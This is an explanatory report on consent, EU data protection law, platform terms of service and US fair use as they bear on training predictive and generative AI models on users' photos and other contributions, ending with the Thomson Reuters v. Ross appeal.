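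Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photo collections, and from February 2017 it used face recognition to group pictures by who was in them. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company told users in 2018 that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Between September 2017 and August 2019, the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets and used the results to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but it kept them.

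The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final in May. The company had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the facial data it had taken from people without their express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos. It paid no fine. The case is about the closest thing to a direct test of whether consent to one predictive use carries over to another, and here it did not. People who wanted their holiday pictures sorted had not agreed to help build a commercial identification product, even though much the same technology did both jobs.

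Clearview AI had no relationship with the people in its photos. It collected pictures from across the web and sold a search service, mostly to police, that matches a photo of a stranger to those pictures and links to where they appeared. The database held about three billion images when the *New York Times* revealed the company's practices in January 2020, and more than 30 billion by 2024. The French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company disputes that European law applies to it. In the United States, a 2022 settlement barred it from selling access to its face database to most private businesses. In March 2025, a judge approved another settlement that gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million.

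Clearview's harm comes more from searching people's photos than from training on them. If the company had trained its model only on the faces of paid volunteers, the people in its database would still have the same complaint, because the service uses their photos to identify them.

All three cases can involve two people whose consent matters, the photographer and the person pictured. A Flickr photographer can license the copyright in a portrait of a friend but cannot consent for the friend to having their face measured. On iNaturalist, usually only the photographer's consent is needed because most photos show wild organisms, and this may explain much of the classifier's easy reception. Predictive models are not necessarily the greater danger to people in photos, since image generators can put a real person's face into a fake scene. In February 2026, data protection authorities issued a joint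 statement about sexual and defamatory images of this kind.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes a way to consult both groups. In one of its imagined cases, a start-up wants to train a generative model and offers to pay several platforms for their users' old photos. A national data protection authority convenes an assembly to learn about the technology and deliberate. Its members include people who never used the platforms, because they may appear in someone else's pictures. An assembly could set conditions that no user could negotiate alone. But someone who voted against the majority's decision has not consented to it and would still need a way to opt out.

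### Purpose limitation in EU law

Under the purpose limitation rule in European law, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Personal data means information about an identifiable living person. A photo of a robin counts as personal data if it comes with the photographer's name or shows where they were on a certain morning.

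An organisation that relied on consent to use data for one purpose generally needs fresh consent, or a different legal ground, to use it for another. If it relied on a ground other than consent, it can test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The GDPR requires it to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data (including its relationship with the people concerned), how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for those people, and any safeguards such as encryption.

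A species classifier on the site where people posted their photos should do well on this test. An image generator that the site sells to advertisers has a weaker link to the original purpose. A face matcher may do worst, because facial data is sensitive and the consequences can include a wrongful arrest. The test has no separate category for generation, but gives it some weight through its consequences. The test also doesn't exactly match contextual integrity. *Beyond Disclosure* points out that the legal idea of a "purpose" is narrower than Nissenbaum's account, which also covers who receives the information and on what conditions.

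EU data protection rules make it easier to reuse personal data for scientific research. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued guidelines in 2026 explaining that such reuse is presumed compatible with the original purpose. A university that trains a model on old observations may therefore not need to run the compatibility test, whether the model is predictive or generative.

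The European Data Protection Board's main statement on training is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It covers all models trained on personal data, and its examples include an image classifier as well as generative AI. The Board gave disappointingly little guidance on compatibility, noting that the test may be relevant and leaving it to national regulators. It wrote much more about legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets an organisation process personal data without consent. The organisation must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

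That last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they gave their data. The Board listed considerations such as whether the data was public, what kind of service collected it, and whether the person has a direct relationship with the organisation. It also warned that people do not necessarily expect training just because a privacy policy mentions it, so a site in iNaturalist's position could not rely on its Privacy Policy alone to show that its users expected it.

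The type of model matters more when the Board considers what a model retains. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, meaning one where the chance of getting someone's training data out, whether by deliberate extraction or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A generative model fine-tuned to imitate a person's voice can never meet that standard. A species classifier that returns only names is much more likely to meet it, but not certain to, because some attacks can reveal whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set.

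### Meta and the old posts

A German court soon had to apply these ideas to a generative model. In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to train its language model on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused the plan that June after the regulator raised concerns, according to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would go ahead. German users had until May 26 to object or make their profiles private, as The Decoder's *Meta can use public Facebook and Instagram data for AI training* reports. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction.

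The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction on May 23, 2025. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI, and reasoned that using the posts disclosed nothing further because they were already public. Meta had also taken steps to remove identifying details and let people opt out. Users could have expected the training from June 10, 2024, when Meta announced it. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the judges could not establish in the urgent proceedings that users could have expected it for older posts, but they still found that users' interests did not outweigh Meta's.

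The court's treatment of older posts weakens the argument from unforeseeability. The court could not find that people in 2012 had expected their posts to train a chatbot, but it allowed the training anyway. The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing and in line with the Board's opinion. Still, an urgent ruling is a weak precedent, and the judges replaced consent with an opportunity to object, which somebody who had stopped using Facebook years earlier could easily have missed.

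People who appeared in other users' posts were in a weaker position. The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges thought, but were not entirely sure, that for third parties this prohibition takes effect only once the person asks Meta to remove the data. To make that request, the person first has to discover that another user has posted about them.

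Opponents have had no more success since. The privacy group noyb had complained about Meta's plans on June 6, 2024. The Irish regulator decided the case on March 16, 2026, and noyb lists it as lost.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in draft in July 2026, deal specifically with generative AI. They cover developers who collect personal data from other people's websites. The law firm Slaughter and May reads them as effectively ruling out consent for scrapers, who have no relationship with the people concerned and cannot ask them all (Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*). The guidelines don't cover platforms and other organisations that train on their own users' data, although these are best placed to ask for consent because they already have a relationship with those users.

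The draft also protects early uploaders less than recent ones in one respect. A developer who scrapes posts going back 20 years, with no direct identifiers, may publish a general notice instead of contacting each author. But if the developer takes recent discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, it must inform them individually. The distinction is practical, but it leaves early uploaders, who had the least reason to expect AI training, among the least likely to hear about it.

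EU governments now want the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a ground for processing personal data for AI. On October 21, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of changes that includes a new Article 88bis. The article would let organisations rely on that ground when they develop or operate an AI system or model, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. It refers to AI generally, so the same rule would cover classifiers and generators. The member states had opposed such a clause in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

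Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. The group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies could use almost anything they have collected over past decades, with no real safeguards. KIberblick points out that developers already rely on legitimate interest, and that the article would settle a legal dispute about this. The text keeps a reference to the right to object. The article is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027.

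### Why a withdrawn photo still counts

A right to object is most useful before training starts. Christine Steffen, of the consumer organisation that sued Meta, warned that data is hard to retrieve once it has gone into the AI. The reason is mathematical and applies to both classifiers and generators.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. The first photo has the value 4, so the weight moves to 2. The second has the value 10, so the weight moves to 6. If the first photographer then withdraws, removing the photo's effect would mean setting the weight to 5, where training on the second photo alone would have put it. Subtracting the 2 that the first photo added gives 4, which is wrong because the first photo also reduced the second photo's step from 5 to 4.

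In a real model, each photo influences every later training step in this way, across millions or billions of weights and many passes through the data. Deleting the original file does not change the weights. Leaving the photo out of the next version's training data does not remove its influence either if developers build that version on the old weights, as iNaturalist did with a series of its monthly releases.

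The reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the photo, which can take months. Developers can reduce the retraining needed by dividing the data among several smaller models and retraining only the one that used the photo, but the smaller models may be less accurate because each learns from fewer examples. Other "unlearning" methods adjust the trained model's weights to approximate the result of retraining, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked. A filter can stop a generative model from showing a memorised picture, but it does not change the weights.

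What remains of a withdrawn contribution in the weights matters less for some models than for others. A withdrawn photo of a robin might shift a classifier's estimate for a future robin photo by a tiny fraction of a percent. If a generator has memorised the photo, it can produce a near copy for a stranger years after the photographer took the original down. A face recognition model may not reproduce any of its training photos, but a person who never agreed to help build it can still object to its effects on others.

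Regulators can order companies to delete models as well as data. The EDPB's possible responses to unlawful training include erasing part or all of the dataset, or the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate. The FTC had already required Everalbum to delete its models. But deleting a model also discards what it learned from people who were glad to contribute, so regulators have to weigh their contributions against the objections of those who refused.

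## How have platforms drawn the line in their terms?

Any limits on what a platform may train are usually in its terms or a linked policy. Slack and Adobe explicitly distinguish between predictive and generative models. Most nature and photo platforms don't, and other companies make a different distinction.

### Slack and Adobe

Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, uses predictive models to suggest channels and emoji and to rank search results. In May 2024 a viral post accused it of training its separate generative product, Slack AI, on customers' data. Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024) explains that the accusation was mistaken, because Slack AI ran on other companies' language models. But Slack had made the mistake easy to make by writing in its policy that it used messages and files to develop "AI/ML models", without specifying which kind. Slack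 admitted that its critics "were right" about the wording and rewrote the policy.

Under Slack's *Privacy Principles*, as of April 2026, Slack analyses messages and files to develop predictive models unless the customer opts out, but trains generative models on them only if the customer opts in. The "customer" is the organisation that runs the workspace, so an employee who objects has to persuade a workspace owner to email Slack. The policy sets no cut-off date for old messages. The companies that supply the language models get no access to customers' data.

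Slack had already promised customers that their data would not leak between workspaces and that they would have a choice about its use. Its engineers said they treated generative models differently because Slack "couldn't make strong enough guarantees" on these points if it trained one on customers' data. A model that recommends channels can only return a channel, but a text generator trained on many companies' messages might reveal one company's plans to another. Slack therefore gives an existing model the relevant messages when somebody asks a question, and the model keeps nothing afterwards.

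Autocomplete is a borderline case because it suggests words, much as generative AI does. Slack takes the suggestions from common public phrases in the user's own workspace. It uses the model it trains across customers only to choose among those suggestions, based on numerical scores and counts of past interactions.

Slack's documents seem to conflict on how much customer data its predictive models use. The principles let customers stop their data "from helping train Slack global models", which serve all customers. But as of June 2026, a Slack help guide says that no customer data is used to train those models, which would leave customers little to opt out of. The difference may come from what Slack counts as customer data. For channel recommendations, an outside model compares the topics of conversations and produces numerical scores, and Slack's own model receives only those scores.

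Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, has faced two protests. In January 2023 photographers noticed a setting, on by default, that let Adobe analyse their files with machine learning. PetaPixel's *Adobe May Be Using Your Photos to Train its AI* (2023) reports that the setting might have been there since the previous August. Adobe replied that it was not using the photos to train image generators, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Says it isn’t Using Your Photos to Train AI Image Generators* (2023). Two months later it released an image generator, Firefly. In June 2024 customers protested again, over a clause about accessing their content "through both automated and manual methods". Adobe said it did not train Firefly on their work, according to ITPro's *Adobe clarifies new terms of service after AI model training concerns*.

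Adobe's terms, which took effect on October 3, 2025, give it two licences to the files people keep on its servers (Adobe, 2025). The first lets Adobe operate the service, for example by making thumbnails and backup copies. The second lets it improve the service by analysing the characteristics of people's files and how they use the software, and users can opt out of it. Adobe promises not to train generative models on users' files, whether stored on its servers or on their own computers. It makes an exception for pictures submitted to Adobe Stock, its image marketplace, which has a separate contract. It can also train a custom model on a customer's files if the customer asks.

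Adobe does not mention training in its licence to improve the service. On its privacy page, as of May 2026, it refers to analysis "using techniques such as machine learning". It was more direct in a December 2023 FAQ, where it explained that it pooled users' content and trained its algorithms on it. Adobe may share files with contractors for this analysis, but it may not let other companies use them to improve their own products. It also prohibits outsiders from training on work that people publish on its portfolio site, Behance.

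Adobe has a commercial reason to keep customers' work out of Firefly. It advertises the generator as "commercially safe" for businesses because Firefly is trained only on content Adobe has rights to, as Axios' *Adobe's pledge* (2024) notes. Adobe pays Stock contributors for training on their work. But Adobe Stock had existed for years before the first Firefly model was trained on it, so many contributors had chosen only to sell their pictures, before they could have known that the pictures would be used to train a generator.

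Under its terms for business customers, Adobe may not train generative models on a customer's data without written consent, unless the training is solely for that customer's benefit. Adobe may, however, use what people type into its generative features, and the resulting output, to improve those features through evaluation and "other techniques". A company can improve a generator without changing its weights, for instance by testing its outputs and adding filters, but the clause does not define where such techniques stop and training begins.

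### Nature and photo platforms

The Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs eBird, where birdwatchers record sightings, and stores their photos and audio recordings in its Macaulay Library. It also makes Merlin, an app that identifies birds. Merlin's photo model was trained on millions of pictures contributed through eBird, according to eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media*.

Contributors grant the Cornell Lab of Ornithology a perpetual licence for any purpose that furthers its research and educational mission. The terms, as published in November 2026, list Merlin among the possible uses but do not mention AI or training. The licence would arguably also cover a free generator that drew birds for biology lessons. The lab seems more worried about generated pictures than eager to make them, since eBird bars contributors from uploading them and warns that inaccurate media makes Merlin less accurate.

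The lab is stricter with outsiders. It will not license photos to other organisations for commercial use without the contributor's permission, and it generally turns down requests for more than 40,000 files. eBird's *Using Macaulay Library media* refers machine learning researchers to iNaturalist's public datasets instead. Cornell therefore protects its own contributors partly by sending researchers to photos from another community.

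Pl@ntNet, a plant identification service run by a French research consortium, is more open about training. Members vote on the quality of one another's photos, and the identification engine learns from the best ones. As of November 2026, its terms put these photos under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. Pl@ntNet's *Using images* explains that outsiders may adapt them, even commercially, if they give credit and share the result under the same licence.

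Pl@ntNet also stores photos from users who have no account and only want a plant identified, and it may use these photos to train its engine to reject blurred or irrelevant pictures. The terms do not mention generative AI. In them, Pl@ntNet promises not to train AI on the name, email address and profile picture of people who sign in with Google, but this promise does not cover their plant photos.

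In April 2024, EyeEm, a photo-sharing community in Berlin, gave itself the right to use members' photos to "train, develop, and improve software, algorithms, and machine-learning models" (Perez, 2024, *Photo-sharing community EyeEm will license users’ photos to train AI*). This clause covers both predictive models, such as a bird classifier, and generative ones, such as an image generator. It also opened old uploads to outside developers. Members had 30 days to remove all their photos, and EyeEm treated anyone who did not as having agreed.

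The Flickr Foundation, a nonprofit that works to preserve Flickr's photos, took the opposite approach with Data Lifeboat, its tool for archiving selections of them. The foundation's *Our Terms of Use* forbids using an archive for any machine learning, or for biometric tracking such as face recognition, without the Flickr members' consent. These terms apply to the archives, not to Flickr itself, and do not distinguish between predictive and generative models.

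| Platform and date of wording | Data | Predictive training | Generative training | Old uploads | Access for other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, April 2026 | Messages and files | In, with opt-out | Out, unless customer opts in | No cut-off date | None for language model suppliers |
| Adobe, October 2025 | Files on Adobe's servers | In, with opt-out | Out, except Adobe Stock | No cut-off date | Contractors only |
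| Cornell Lab, November 2026 | Bird photos, sounds and video | In, under a broad clause | Not mentioned | Perpetual licence | Noncommercial, unless contributor permits more |
| Pl@ntNet, November 2026 | Plant photos | In | Not mentioned | No cut-off date | Anyone, under the public licence |
| EyeEm, April 2024 | Photos | In, unless deleted | In, unless deleted | Included | Yes, by licence |

### LinkedIn, Meta and Zoom

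LinkedIn also separates the two uses, but unlike Slack, it trains generative models on members' data by default. In September 2024 members discovered a setting, already on, that let the company train these models on their profiles and posts. Switching it off did not undo earlier training. The setting applied only to models that generate content, so members who objected to other machine learning had to fill in a form. LinkedIn at first left out members in the EU, the UK and Switzerland, then included them from November 2025, again with an opt-out. The Dutch data protection authority warned that this would cover information dating back to 2003.

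Meta gave people in the EU, but not Americans, a form for objecting to the language model training that the Cologne court allowed.

Zoom, the video-calling company, ended up with a promise that covers both predictive and generative AI. In March 2023 it added terms that let it use some customer data for machine learning, including training. Few people noticed until August, when the clause caused an outcry. Zoom first promised not to train AI on audio, video or chat without consent. Within days it dropped the reference to consent and stated that it did not use such content, or shared screens and attachments, to train its own or other companies' AI models. That promise covers models that transcribe speech or detect spam as well as those that generate text.

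### What does a licence to "improve the service" cover?

Suppose a photo site's terms, written in 2012, let it copy members' pictures "to operate and improve the service". The site trains a classifier that tags photos so that members can search for "robin". Search was part of the service in 2012, and the tags improve it, so the licence probably covers the training. If the site instead trains an image generator and sells advertisers subscriptions to it, members can argue that the site has used their photos to build a new product, and a judge could plausibly agree.

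But this result is mostly due to what the model is for. A classifier sold to a drone manufacturer doesn't improve the photo site either, while a text generator that describes pictures to blind members does. The type of model matters because generators are more often new products and classifiers are more often parts of existing ones.

American courts have faced similar questions about whether a licence covers technology that appeared after it was signed. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), a federal appeals court decided that a 1969 licence to use a song in a film and show the film on television did not extend to videocassettes, partly because the parties could not have bargained over home video players in 1969. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), a different appeals court considered the 1939 licence under which Disney used Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in *Fantasia*. That licence allowed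 recording in any manner, medium or form, and the court found those words broad enough to include videocassettes.

On this reasoning, Cornell's licence for "any purposes" within its mission should cover more uses than Adobe's, which is "solely" for internal analysis. But the reasoning comes from contracts between businesses that could negotiate. When a company writes standard terms that the other side can only accept or refuse, courts tend to interpret ambiguities against the company, which helps contributors.

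An explicit promise not to train on users' contributions can protect contributors where copyright may not. If training turns out to be fair use, a platform needs no copyright licence for it, but its promise may still bind it by contract.

### Changing the terms afterwards

Platforms can rewrite terms they find too narrow. In July 2023 Google changed "language models" to "AI models" in the part of its privacy policy that describes using public information to help train them. It also added its chatbot, Bard, to an example that had mentioned Google Translate. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* cites Google's update as a sign that US regulators responded late.

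The FTC responded on February 13, 2024, with a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). It warns that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using consumers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The FTC pointed to its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, which had changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data without telling them. It brought a similar case against a genetic testing company in 2023. The warning applies to AI training in general, so a platform that quietly started using old photos to train a classifier would face the same risk as one that used them to train a generator.

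The warning was still on the FTC's website at the end of May 2026, though its political backing has weakened. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency had removed at least three other posts on AI from the same period. The warning is a staff blog post and has no legal force of its own, but the agency still applies the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices to privacy promises.

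In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of breaking its privacy policy in 2014 by giving nearly three million users' photos to an unrelated company. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* identifies the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. Clarifai trained face recognition models on the photos and deleted both the photos and the models in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. OkCupid paid no fine. The case supports the principle that a platform must keep its promises, including when the resulting model is predictive. It does not test the harder part of the warning, about rewriting a policy, because the FTC accused OkCupid only of breaking its existing one.

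The FTC's approach also protects people only when a company breaks a promise. Someone who accepted a very broad clause in 2012 may have no grounds for complaint when the platform begins training. A company can also avoid the charge of secrecy by announcing the change, as EyeEm did by emailing its members.

### How far do the promises bind?

Adobe's promise is the stronger of the two because it is in the contract. Users should still read the clauses as well as the summaries beside them, which Adobe says are not legally binding. In one summary, users "choose" to help improve the products, but the binding clause allows Adobe to analyse their content until they opt out. Beta testers agree to this analysis even if they have opted out elsewhere. Adobe can also change the terms. It promises notice of important changes, but users who disagree have to stop using the software, which is hard for a photographer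 whose work depends on Photoshop.

Slack promises in its published principles not to train generative models on customers' messages, but its supplemental terms don't distinguish between predictive and generative models. Under those terms, customers instruct Salesforce to use their data "to train models" for services they have access to. The terms refer customers to the principles for instructions on opting out. If Slack trained a generative model on customers' messages, it could argue that the terms allowed this, but regulators could treat its public promise as deceptive.

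Cornell's terms leave it unclear whether revisions apply to old uploads. Contributors accept changes by continuing to submit media, so someone who stopped before a revision has a good argument that the original licence still governs their photos. If someone uploads another photo after a revision, the new terms might apply to everything they have contributed or only to that photo.

### Principle or public alarm?

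Slack bases its distinction between predictive and generative AI on the principle that models should not reproduce people's data. It applies this principle to predictive models too, promising not to build them in a way that could reproduce customers' data, but it found the promise hardest to keep with generative models. Adobe's distinction has more to do with its market, since many of its customers make pictures for a living and others want to use generated images without being sued.

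Both companies' practices predated the protests. Slack AI already used outside models when the viral post appeared, and Adobe had denied training generators on customers' photos before Firefly was released. The protests mainly changed the wording, especially on generative AI. In 2023 photographers had also complained that Adobe's machine learning analysis was on by default, and for individual users it still is. Some institutional accounts are opted out automatically, including those of staff and students at Evergreen State College, according to the college's *Adobe AI Model Training and Content Analysis*.

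Slack defends its default by arguing that it can only build features such as emoji suggestions and better search by studying how people use the product. Customers who opt out keep those features. This is a reasonable case for training predictive models by default with an opt-out, but it would also apply to a generative model that was useful and did not leak customer data. LinkedIn's controls are harder to explain by any principle about consent. Members could refuse generative training with a switch but had to submit a form to object to other training, although both used the same profiles.

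## Is training a non-generative model fair use in the United States?

A platform's promises about training matter less if fair use lets anyone in the United States train on the photos without asking. In September 2026, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided that the developer of a predictive model had infringed copyright. Before that, training predictive models had looked like fair use for about twenty years, because appeals courts had repeatedly allowed companies and libraries to copy whole works, sometimes millions of them, to search or compare them.

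### Non-expressive use

Sag has argued since 2009 that the earlier cases share a feature he calls non-expressive use, which means copying a work without conveying its original expression to anyone. Suppose a researcher copies a thousand recent novels in full onto a computer, counts how often each author uses the word "suddenly", and publishes only a table of the counts. The counts are facts about the novels, and nobody would read the table instead of a novel.

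Sag argues that copying a work only for a machine to process should usually be fair use, even when the copier takes the whole work and makes money from the result. Sag reasons that, because copyright protects only expression, the owner's exclusive rights exist to stop others from supplying that expression to the public. Copying for a machine does not supply it to anyone, so it does not cause the kind of harm that copyright law exists to prevent.

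Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to reach a wide audience, used similar reasoning when it asked the government to let researchers break the digital locks on books and films, which American law normally forbids. The researchers wanted to analyse large collections of these works by computer. In 2021 the government made an exception for this research, after the Copyright Office advised that the research was likely to be fair use.

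Whether a use is "non-expressive" depends on what reaches the public. The phrase is not in the copyright statute, and judges have mostly called such copying transformative instead, a label that depends on the purpose of the copying.

### Thumbnails, student essays and scanned books

The first of these cases began when Leslie Kelly, a photographer of the American West, found 35 of his photos in an image search engine run by a company called Arriba Soft. Arriba's software had downloaded the full-size pictures, made thumbnails and then deleted the full-size copies. Search results showed the thumbnails, which blurred when enlarged. Clicking on a thumbnail opened the full-size picture within Arriba's own page, which loaded it from the website where Arriba had found it. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) decided that the thumbnails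 were fair use, but did not rule on the full-size display. Kelly's photos were meant to be looked at, and the thumbnails did not replace them. They helped people find pictures and could even send visitors to Kelly's website.

The same court went further in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), which concerned Google's image search. Perfect 10 sold access to photos of nude models and had licensed small versions for mobile phones, so Google's thumbnails could have competed with those versions. The judges found no evidence that anyone had downloaded the thumbnails to a phone. They thought that turning a picture into a pointer to information was valuable enough to outweigh the hypothetical harm.

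Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, kept full copies of students' essays to compare with later ones. Teachers saw a report on how much of an essay matched other sources. Four high school students sued Turnitin's owner, and in *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled against them. The court accepted that the company was making money from complete copies, but found that its purpose had nothing to do with what the essays expressed. The students also argued that the archive would make their essays harder to sell, because a buyer who handed one in would get caught. The court replied that the relevant harm under copyright law comes from products that replace a work, and Turnitin did not replace anyone's essay.

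The copying was much larger in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), where a group of university libraries had built a searchable database of more than ten million scanned works. For books still in copyright, a search showed only the pages where a word appeared and how often. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, found this use plainly transformative. Authors said they could have sold licences for searching, but the court would not count lost fees unless the use served as a substitute for the books.

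Google had scanned over 20 million books and, unlike HathiTrust, showed some of their text. A search returned up to three snippets, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently blocked parts of every book. Researchers working for the plaintiffs spent weeks trying to piece books together and never recovered more than 16% of one. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit found this to be fair use too. The court accepted that a reader who needed only a date might find it in a snippet and not buy the book, but it reasoned that the author's copyright did not cover the date, which was a fact.

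The Second Circuit found a limit to fair use in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search the transcripts, much as Google let users search books. But subscribers could also watch the results in clips of up to ten minutes, often long enough to show an entire news item. The court ruled that providing these clips was not fair use.

### Why a species classifier seems to fit

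Under these precedents, the developer of a species classifier has a good case for fair use. The developer copies whole photos, but Arriba and Google also copied whole works. Users see none of the original, not even a thumbnail or a snippet, and a species name cannot substitute for a photo.

The Copyright Office's 2025 report on generative AI supports this conclusion. The Office thought training was most likely to be transformative when the developer uses the model for research, or in a closed system that limits it to a task that does not replace the works it was trained on. The Office gave the example of a language model trained on books, articles and social media posts for use in content moderation. A classifier that only names birds is at least as confined as that model.

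These precedents do not fit a classifier perfectly. The image and book search engines led users back to the works, which courts counted in their favour, but a classifier does not lead anyone to the photographers. An app that shows a photo beside the suggested name is retrieving that photo, and the display needs its own justification. Turnitin is probably the better precedent, since its reports did not promote the essays either. None of these cases concerned a model that learned from the works and could then run without them.

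Searching books and classifying images also require different amounts of copying. Google could argue that it needed to scan every book because a search engine cannot find a book it has not scanned, whereas a classifier can learn to recognise robins without using any one particular photo of them.

### How Ross trained its search engine

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* tested the argument on a predictive model that searched legal texts. Judge Montgomery-Reeves set out the facts for the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2026).

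Anyone may freely copy American judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters makes money from them through Westlaw, a research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Clicking on a headnote takes the user to the passage it summarises.

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a new legal research tool. A lawyer would type a question in ordinary language, and the software would pick the most relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions. It did not generate text or display headnotes.

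Ross needed examples of questions and good answers to train the model. It first tried to license Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters does not let anyone use Westlaw to develop a competing platform, according to the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023). Ross then hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers had labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

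The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, because that was easier than inventing questions. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In the terms of the robin example, the inputs in Ross's training data, and often the right answers too, came from the work of Westlaw's editors.

Ross charged about as much as Westlaw and advertised itself as an alternative. Its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms did switch. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, but the case continued.

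### Two rulings from the same trial judge

The trial judge was Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge filling in at the Delaware district court. In September 2023 he left most of the case, including fair use, to a jury. He thought the copying might be transformative if Ross had used the headnotes only to train its model on patterns of language that would help it find passages in opinions, but would be harder to defend if Ross had used them to make its software reproduce the editors' creative drafting. This distinction is close to the one between predictive and generative models.

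Bibas later postponed the trial and invited both sides to argue the point again. He issued a revised opinion for the District of Delaware in February 2025, remarking that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a jury. The ABA Journal reports that he found Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes Thomson Reuters had claimed, and that the rest would have to go to trial.

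An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording was close to the questions in the memos but different from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts in unusual detail and kept the 2,243 headnotes for which no reasonable juror could doubt that the memo writers had copied the headnote and not the opinion.

Bibas no longer thought fair use depended on what the model had learned. He decided the question of purpose against Ross because it had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool. He also found that the copying harmed a potential market for legal AI training data. But he sided with Ross on the amount taken, because its users never saw a headnote. That reasoning comes from the Google Books case and is very close to Sag's.

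In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Matthew Sag questioned how Ross's use could fail to be transformative when its outputs did not replicate the headnotes. Sag also thought Bibas was wrong to call market harm "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use", because the Supreme Court's more recent decisions do not rank the factors. Bibas limited the ruling's reach with a caveat, noted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), that "only non-generative AI" was before him. He meant this as a warning to people involved in generative AI cases, but it also confirms that Ross lost even though its AI was non-generative.

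### "An ordinary copyright case"

Bibas let Ross appeal before the remaining headnotes went to trial. Authors Alliance (2025) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed briefs supporting Ross.

Ross also gained a promising precedent in April 2026, when the Third Circuit ruled for UpCodes, a company that publishes building standards online without permission from the organisation that wrote them. Governments had made the standards law, and the judges agreed that UpCodes would probably succeed in showing fair use, as Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* explains. Ross's lawyer began the oral argument in June by telling the judges that this decision required them to rule for Ross, according to the transcript published by the Third Circuit (2026). Ross, however, could have trained its model without copying any headnotes, while UpCodes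 could not have published the law without copying the standards.

Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw. On September 29, 2026, all three judges ruled against Ross. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case" although Ross had presented it as one about the future of legal AI.

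The Third Circuit first considered whether the headnotes could be copyrighted, and found that they met the low threshold for originality. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that editors had to choose which legal point to cover and how much background to include, then describe it all accurately and briefly. Bibas had thought that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion could be original, because an editor had selected the words. The Third Circuit did not decide this, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

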